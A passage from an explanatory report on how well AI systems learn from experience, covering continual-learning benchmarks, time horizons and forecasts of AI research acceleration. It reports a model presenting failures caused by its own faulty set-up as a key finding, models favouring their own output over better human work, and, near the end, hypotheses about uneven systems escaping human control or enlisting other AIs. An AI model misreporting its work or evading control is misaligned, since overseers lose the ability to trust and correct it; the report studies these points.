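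This is the best evidence from these tests that newer models benefit more from practice, but it isn't very precise. Epoch AI now usually runs each experiment only five times, and the gain of five objectives comes from one of several settings. In July, an outside audit by Generality Labs had concluded that the way the test handled notes and summaries made models look worse at learning than they might be. Epoch AI accepted much of this criticism but chose to keep testing how well models organise their own notes.

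### Whether GPT-6 Astra learned or started out better

Epoch AI recruited 15 people to play the game under similar conditions, and 13 stayed in the study. They came from the personal and professional networks of the test's creators, and their experience with the game varied. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, Epoch AI reported that frontier models were scoring above the median person on average and occasionally matching the best person, who completed all 21 objectives.

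Astra's first results depended on one powerful card that let it avoid much of the game's fatigue and travel. With the card, it got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts, according to *Benjamin Ou*, Epoch AI's page listing the researcher's reports. The best human player had used the same approach. Epoch AI called it legitimate but banned the card to test learning across the whole game rather than the discovery of one trick. Astra's published score comes from games without the card.

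Neither result shows that Astra improved through practice. Epoch AI's account of the benchmark gives a learning score for Opus 5.5 and a range for "other frontier models", but no separate figure for Astra. If Astra falls in that range, practice added two or three objectives, and most of its score probably came from playing well in its first two games. Astra may have learned the card's value by playing, since earlier models had used the card without exploiting it fully. But it could also look up any card's text and might have worked out the strategy before its first game. A record of when it first used the strategy would help show which happened.

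A low learning score is also ambiguous, because the control includes two games. A system that mastered the game during the first would do as well in the second as in the tenth, so it would score zero, as would a system that never improved. Astra might have mastered the game that quickly, since ARC Prize found that it needed fewer actions than people to learn the games in ARC-AGI-3. To check, Epoch AI would need to compare Astra's play early and late in the first game, or its first game with its second.

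### Feedback and revision in professional work

*Continual Learning Exam* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, October 2026) tested systems on longer assignments from 89 professional roles. It has 120 tasks with five levels each, and later levels use results from earlier ones. In one task, a team's chip uses an old version of an open-source processor design. The system has to list the bug fixes the team has missed, diagnose a faulty counter, adapt the fixes, check the chip's security, and write error notices for customers.

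The system must pass one level to reach the next, and any level it doesn't reach counts as a failure. To pass, it has to satisfy every item on a checklist, which averages 27 items per level. In one version of the exam, it gets a single attempt at each level. In the other, a system that fails is told which checklist category it failed and can try once more.

The researchers tested 17 combinations of a model and a harness. Feedback and a second attempt raised the median combination's completion rate by 5.3 percentage points, and 16 of the 17 improved. The best combination, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, went from completing 42.2% of levels to 47.7%, and finished all five levels in 28 of the 120 tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 improved most, from 27.0% to 40.2%.

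These gains can't be credited to learning alone, because a second attempt can succeed by luck. Suppose a system passes each level it attempts 60% of the time. It would complete 27.7% of all levels on average, since it often fails before reaching the later ones. If a second attempt turned one in eight failures into a pass, the pass rate would rise to 65% and completion to 32.8%. That gain of about five points is similar to the median gain in the exam, and it requires no useful feedback. A second attempt also gives the AI grader another chance to pass good work that it wrongly failed. The grader agreed with people on 96.9% of checklist items, but one grading mistake is enough to fail a level.

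The low rate of completing whole tasks isn't clear evidence of poor learning either. With two attempts, the median combination passed the first level in 62.5% of tasks and all five levels in 8.3%. A system with a 62.5% chance of passing each level would pass all five 9.5% of the time. Systems therefore seem to have done about as well on later levels, once they reached them, as on the first. Later levels are more demanding, so this could reflect some learning, but the tasks in which a system reaches them may also be easier.

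Zhao and colleagues point out that clearing a system's memory before each task would help measure the value of retained knowledge, but they didn't run this comparison. The exam is therefore better evidence of how well systems complete long, connected projects than of how much they learn from them. It does show that the choice of harness affects scores. With the same six models and two attempts, the average was 28.2% with the Hermes-Agent harness and 16.8% with OpenClaw.

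### A head start or a better method

Even when a control shows that memory helps, it may not show whether the system used its experience to start faster or became better at the work itself. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these effects in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*. They tested five AI agents on series of three to five machine-learning problems, such as forecasting traffic, and allowed 30 minutes for most problems. One copy of each agent kept its files and conversation from problem to problem, while another started afresh each time.

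All five agents found good solutions sooner with memory. A quarter of the way through the allotted time, their best solutions scored an average of 24 points higher with memory than without it, on a 100-point scale. By the deadline, the difference had shrunk to 1.2 points. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended with clearly better solutions, averaging 7.6 points higher. The other four ended between 0.9 points worse and 0.4 points better.

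Much of the advantage of the agents with memory came from producing a first working solution sooner, by about nine minutes for both Sonnet 4.6 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. When the researchers removed the effects of an earlier start and a better first solution, none of these agents had an advantage. So memory seems to have provided a head start but not a better way of doing research. This comparison is slightly biased against the agents with memory, because an agent that starts with a better solution has less room to improve it.

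In the same study, agents worked on one series of forecasting problems. Some received notes from earlier problems in that series, some received notes from an unrelated series as a placebo, and some received none. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, relevant and irrelevant notes improved the final result by similar amounts. The benefit may have come from general advice that applied to both series, or from chance, since the researchers ran most comparisons only once. If they had compared only notes with no notes, the agents would have appeared to be reusing relevant lessons.

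Qin and colleagues also describe AgentCL, a test by Shu and colleagues (2026) with controlled series of tasks in coding, research and language reasoning. It is distinctive in testing whether an agent can combine what it learned from different earlier tasks, as an employee does when a new project needs one colleague's method and another department's data.

*AHABENCH* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared learning from an explanation with working out a method alone. A model first tried a computation, then received either just the correct answer or the answer with an explanation and working code. It then had to do the same computation on new inputs. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 94% of the new problems after the full explanation and 6% after the answer alone. GPT-5.4 solved 78% and 34%, respectively. All seven models did much better with the explanation, but they could adapt the supplied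 code, so the difference measures how well they follow a given method more than how deeply they understood it.

Another part of AhaBench tests something closer to learning by discovery. A model questions a partner to solve a mystery story, either with no earlier experience or after seeing the solutions to six other stories. Of five models, only Qwen 3.6 Plus improved by more than the choice of stories could readily explain, from 24.5 to 37.1 points out of 100. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gained only 2.8 points but still had the highest final score, 44.4.

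### Length of experience and human scores

The tests differ in how much experience they provide and how recent their results are.

| Test | Length of experience | Control with little or no experience | People tested | Newest models named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continual Learning Bench | 12 to 120 problems | Yes | None | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 |
| EBR-bench | 10 games, or roughly 20 to 40 hours for an experienced person | Yes, two games | 13 | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra |
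| Continual Learning Exam | 120 tasks with up to five levels each | No | None | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Continual AutoResearch | Three to five problems, usually of 30 minutes | Yes | None | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 |
| AhaBench | Seven mysteries, one taught method, or a simulated year of business | For the mysteries and taught methods | None | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 |

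In the simulated year, the model runs a vending-machine business and sees at most eight summaries of recent events before each decision. Older events can help it only through the state of the business, such as the stock it has already bought, so the simulation doesn't test a year's memory.

Most of the results are also for models from before September 2026, and learning scores on EBR-bench rose from about zero to between two and five objectives in roughly three months. The weak results on Continual Learning Bench may therefore no longer hold for the best models, which have not yet been tested on it.

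### What the tests leave out

Human scores matter more for measuring sample efficiency than for measuring the other three parts of human-like learning. EBR-bench includes them, but Epoch AI calculates learning differently for people than for models, by comparing people's last two games with their first two. People also knew that their early games didn't count, which may make their improvement look larger. The results therefore allow a comparison of how well people and models play after practice, but not a precise comparison of how much each improved.

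The tests cover retention only over short periods. In the poker task, two of the three opponents return after 30 or 45 hands away, which tests whether a system can still use what it learned about them. All of these systems keep their experience in notes, files or context, so the reported results don't show whether a system that updated its weights from experience would avoid catastrophic forgetting.

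Most tests of transfer stay within one kind of work, such as solving a new mystery after solving others. *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) is a harder test for embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated environment. An agent practises two basic tasks, then attempts an advanced one that builds on them. Continual Learning Exam lets systems keep their memory across 12 professional fields, so it could test transfer across a much wider range of work, but only if researchers added comparison runs with the memory cleared.

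Systems have even less chance to choose what to learn. EBR-bench allows some choice, because a model decides which decks and strategies to try in its practice games. In most of the other tests, researchers choose the problems and their order. No test requires a system to notice that it lacks a skill, find a way to practise it and judge when it has practised enough.

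## Whether more training fills the gaps

AI systems usually learn less from their own experience than they could, so developers have to close most gaps in the systems' abilities during training, before release. Companies have closed many gaps this way. Whether more training of the same kind will close the rest depends partly on why those gaps exist.

### Text, automatic checks and replays

Language models are broad largely because the web covers almost every subject. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, Andrew Ng argues that developers have now used nearly all of the open web, and that progress has become piecemeal. To improve a model at one programming language or one area of finance, researchers find or generate text about it, remove duplicates and poor writing, and paraphrase the rest. A skill that leaves little trace in text can stay weak. Ng's examples are using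 simple websites reliably and writing in certain styles that many editors could learn.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can take a model beyond what people have written, but only where a program can check the result. Mathematics has the best checks, because a computer can verify every step of a proof written in a suitable language. Claude helped find the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and the Lean and Mathlib communities verified the proof this way.

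The proof is one of the strongest results from any AI system, and mathematics is where we would expect such results if automatic checking drives progress. A model can propose a step in a proof, have it checked immediately, and try another if it fails, repeating this thousands of times. But mathematics is also unusually well documented, so we can't tell from the proof how much of the ability came from checking and how much from text.

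Patel thinks that checking is not enough, and his essay of June 2026 adds a second condition, "grindability". A domain is grindable if developers can run many attempts in parallel, in a simulator that always responds the same way and can restart from the same point. Programming qualifies because a developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project with one feature missing. Patel has heard that agents are especially good at the programming language Go. Go projects manage outside packages in one standard way, while Python has many competing frameworks, which give agents a much larger space to search.

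Replays matter because small improvements take many attempts to detect. Suppose one early choice in a task raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%. By the usual standards of a clinical trial (5% significance and 80% power), detecting the difference takes about 1,600 attempts with that choice and 1,600 without it. A simulator might run these in an afternoon. An entrepreneur would have to start thousands of companies and wait years to see which ones survived. Patel's other examples of work that nobody can replay include winning court cases and helping a candidate win an election. People can't repeat this work thousands of times either, so a good campaign manager must learn in some other way, perhaps by working out what went wrong in a single defeat.

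### Computer use as a test case

In computer use, a model operates ordinary software by reading the screen and controlling the mouse and keyboard. The results are easy to check, since an order either went through or didn't, but the tasks are much harder to repeat many times. If a developer sent a thousand agents through the same checkout on Amazon's website, Amazon would detect and block them. Developers can build copies of popular websites and applications, but this has taken a lot of labour. Patel considers this difficulty an underrated reason why computer use has improved more slowly than programming and mathematics. He adds that pretraining data contains much less good visual material than text, and that an hour of video takes up about a million tokens of context.

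GPT-6 Astra's scores seem to fit this explanation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard math problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, in which a model carries out tasks on a computer. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work rather than computer use.

These percentages can't be compared directly, because each depends on how hard the designers made the test, and nobody has given all three tests to the same group of people. The scoring also differs. OpenAI's figure for OSWorld includes partial credit for unfinished tasks and covers only tasks that work without internet access. If every task had five equal steps, a system that always completed four would score 80% with partial credit and 0% without it.

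Comparing two models on the same test avoids some of these problems. The last column of this table shows Astra's gain over GPT-5.6 Sol as a percentage of the points Sol was missing. On FrontierMath, for example, Sol was 17.0 points short of 100%, and Astra scored 14.6 points higher than Sol, which is 86% of that gap.

| Test | Kind of work | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Share of missing points gained |
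|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% | 86% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | Locating items on a screen | 76.9% | 92.7% | 68% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work in a command line | 37.3% | 57.9% | 33% |
| AutomationBench | Professional work | 18.1% | 41.4% | 28% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Computer use | 65.7% | 72.6% | 20% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | Programming | 47.5% | 53.3% | 11% |
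| DeepSWE 1.1 | Programming | 72.7% | 74.1% | 5% |

Mathematics improved most, as Patel would expect. But the two programming tests improved less than OSWorld, and they should have improved more if grindability explained everything. A comparison of two models can't refute his argument, which concerns a longer period. The easy gains in programming may have come earlier, and OpenAI may have put more effort into computer use for this release. The large gain on ScreenSpot-Pro also suggests that finding the right button is becoming less of an obstacle than finishing a long task.

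Epoch AI's Capabilities Index can also be used to compare abilities, because it adjusts for the difficulty of each test. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 overall, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall but 167 for software engineering. Both companies can train heavily on programming and mathematics, yet Astra is relatively stronger at mathematics and Fable at software engineering, so what a company chooses to train must matter as well as what it can train.

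Patel expects computer use to improve quickly once models can build accurate copies of applications for other models to practise on. More speculatively, he suggests that a model might build a simulation of its work and rehearse there, which he calls dreaming. EfficientZero, an earlier game-playing program, did something similar. After two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game, it would probably beat a person who had practised for the same time, because it played dozens of imagined games for every real step. But a jury or a market is much harder to simulate than a video game, and a model that practised in a poor simulation would learn the simulation's errors.

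### A general problem solver or one domain at a time

According to Patel, the leading companies are betting that training on millions of checkable tasks, in thousands of varied environments, will produce a general ability to solve problems, so they won't need a simulator for everything. A model would learn to keep working for weeks despite mistakes and ambiguity, then apply that skill to starting a business or running a campaign. The main argument for the bet is Amodei's comparison with pretraining, where broader text led to broader abilities.

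The rival prediction is that each new domain will keep needing its own data. In December 2025, Patel pointed to the many companies that build practice environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argued that this work would soon be pointless if models were about to learn such things on the job. He quoted the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compared spending billions of dollars on experts' examples to building the expert systems of earlier decades, for which programmers wrote down specialists' knowledge by hand. In Hanson's terms, these examples would be a large addition of content.

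Robotics is Patel's clearest example. With very little training, people can operate today's robots by remote control and do useful work with them. Patel argues that the hardware is therefore good enough, and that a system that learned as people do would largely solve robotics. Developers instead have to collect examples from a thousand homes to teach a robot to pick up dishes.

The companies' spending is weaker evidence than it looks. A company that expected its models to learn on the job in three years would still want to sell a good spreadsheet assistant now. Teaching a common skill once is also cheaper than having every customer's copy learn it separately. Patel accepts this for tools that everyone uses, but thinks most jobs also need skills specific to one company.

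Ng's position falls between the two predictions. He thinks models generalise to a limited degree, and that this and piecemeal improvements will continue to drive rapid progress. But he expects many more years of hard work.

A controlled experiment could help decide between them. Researchers would take two copies of one model and give only one extra training on mathematics and programming. Both copies would then do work that can't be checked automatically, such as advising a business, and people who didn't know which copy was which would grade the results. Comparisons between released models can't isolate the effect of the extra training, because a newer model usually also differs in size and pretraining data.

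Trends in test scores provide some indirect evidence. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that the speed-up might not extend to work that is harder to check. It found no similar acceleration on WeirdML V2, where models can't use external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on working without tools. If so, a fairly small change in working conditions limited how far the training carried over. But Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

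Todd (2026) takes the opposite view in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*. He argues that AI can be worse at a task without improving slowly at it, and that it is just a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check. In his view, the standard training methods still work on these tasks but take longer, and models also generalise from checkable tasks to others. He allows that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

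### How long a task AI can complete

The evaluation nonprofit METR measures progress by the length of task that a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and finds the length at which the model succeeds half the time. This length is the model's time horizon. The usual calculation assumes that success depends on the logarithm of the human time:

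P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. If b were 0.8, a model with a horizon of 27 hours would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 4.8 hours. So people can't rely on a model with a 27-hour horizon to finish three days of work.

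According to METR (2026), the longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In July 2025, METR compared existing tests from several domains. Horizons were an hour or more for many reasoning and programming tests but only a few minutes for computer use, although most were growing at broadly similar rates. So computer use was behind early on, but it was improving at roughly the same pace.

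Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. That is tenfold growth in a year, compared with a little more than threefold before. The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on programming and optimisation.

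Estimates for long tasks are uncertain because few such tasks exist and people have completed even fewer of them. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's earlier tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March thought this far too low.

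Equal multiples may not represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming the logarithmic relationship. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those that take 30 minutes, but difficulty rose steadily after that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This easier range can't explain the faster doubling since March 2025, because the longest horizon had already reached about an hour by then.

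METR's new tests also include work that requires judgment, and models did much worse on it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one test, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues still found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks, which is consistent with Todd's distinction between being behind and not improving.

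A two-year lag can be a large gap. If a model's horizon for judgment-based work trailed its horizon for checkable work by two years, and both doubled every 3.6 months, the first would be about a hundredth of the second, or 16 minutes when the other was 27 hours. Both would eventually pass any fixed human standard, such as a week of work, and in that sense training would have filled the gap. But the ratio between them would stay the same, so the profile would remain just as uneven.

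### From test tasks to ordinary work

Horizons also appear to be shorter in real research than in METR's tests. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of the research tasks staff give them that would take a person two to four hours. This suggests a 50% horizon of roughly three hours, about a ninth of METR's longest. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) finds a larger difference at 80% success, where horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

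Naam's ratios compare company data with extrapolations rather than with horizons METR measured for the same models, so they partly reflect extrapolation errors. The tasks also differ, since a test task normally comes with complete instructions and a definite goal, while a researcher's request may depend on earlier experiments and unwritten preferences. Researchers may also keep the easiest work for themselves or delegate it without recording it. Still, a difference this large is a good reason not to treat METR's horizons as the length of job an AI can take over.

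Epoch AI has tested models on its own employees' work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October round, meeting an average of 65% of the items on Epoch AI's checklists. Epoch AI would still have rejected their work or sent it back on every task.

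The items that models miss may also be the hardest. Models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An experienced researcher would probably have suspected the set-up first. No automatic check would have caught the mistake, because the program ran and produced numbers.

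In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the test in November with six recent models. None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Models with nearly equal test scores can evidently differ a lot in how well they do ordinary work.

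In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference could make it harder to extend the current kind of training to work that can't be checked automatically. One way to train a model on such work is to have another model grade it, but if the grader favours work like its own over better human work, training will reinforce the faults both models share.

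These results come from one small organisation, and its tasks need more writing and judgment than many office jobs do. The standard is also all or nothing, so a model could improve for a long time before it passed any task. Hong and colleagues removed one task, basic chart-making, from the October round because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. Epoch AI has partly automated this work.

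### Consequences for forecasts

AI research is a set of tasks, some of them checkable. A system that was very good at it might discover better training methods and use them to remove its own weaknesses. Or it might speed up only the parts it was good at and leave the rest to people. Suppose that writing code takes 60% of the time in a research project, and choosing experiments and interpreting results takes the other 40%. If AI makes the coding 100 times faster and changes nothing else, the whole project goes about 2.5 times faster, and even instant coding would add almost nothing to that.

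METR tried to measure such a speed-up directly in a pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Researchers randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave everyone eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a comparison of different projects, but a script's running time is easy to measure, and the experiment doesn't show whether Fable 5 would help as much with deciding what to study.

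*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's broader assessment of Anthropic as a whole. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought that AI's own research work probably caused most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop it. Readers can't check much of the reasoning, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of this evidence also had several plausible interpretations. The twofold figure is based on Epoch AI's index of test scores, so it is better evidence of faster progress in the strongest abilities than in the weakest.

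Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers whether the process could sustain itself. For this to happen, better AI would have to supply more research labour, that labour would have to produce more progress even with a fixed amount of computing power, and that progress would have to yield better AI. He thinks the assessment rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power would prevent such a speed-up. But a shortage could still limit progress later, and some new methods may work only in ever larger training runs.

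People still do the steps that models did worst in Epoch AI's test. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's staff continued to set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

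Patel doubts that automated researchers could solve the problem of learning if they lacked a child's basic learning abilities. Todd replies in effect that they may not need those abilities, because discovering a more efficient learning algorithm is probably a task whose results can be checked. An experimenter can train a model with the new algorithm and measure how much data it needs to reach a given score. Todd thinks this could lead to a discovery in as little as a year. This test is sound, but it can be expensive. Researchers can repeat it thousands of times on small models, but only a few times if an algorithm's advantages appear only in a billion-dollar training run. Whether researchers with weak learning abilities can invent a better learning algorithm may therefore depend on how well results from small models predict those from large ones.

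Morris and colleagues suspect that unevenness will last, though they acknowledge that a sufficiently advanced system could direct its own learning and remove its relative weaknesses. In either case, they warn against tracking only the minimum level a system reaches across all abilities, because a sudden jump in one area could have large effects long before that minimum reaches human level. Forecasts of software attacks, for example, depend mostly on a few strong abilities, while predicting whether AI will take over a whole occupation depends on the weakest ability the job requires.

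They offer two further hypotheses, both untested. The first is that very uneven systems will tend to complement workers, since people remain valuable wherever the AI is weak. A company whose AI handles 19 of the 20 steps in a job may still need someone for the last one, although it might need far fewer people in total. The second is that more even systems might have little effect on jobs until they became cheaper than people for the same quality of work, and then replace workers quickly and on a large scale.

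The second hypothesis is that uneven systems pose less risk of escaping human control, because they would need people's help with the parts of a complex plan they couldn't carry out. Morris and colleagues also warn that a system with superhuman skill in one field and little grasp of context might pursue a narrow goal without anticipating the harm it would cause. The reassuring part of the hypothesis assumes that only people can make up for a system's weaknesses, but a system that could call on another AI with different strengths might not need a person.
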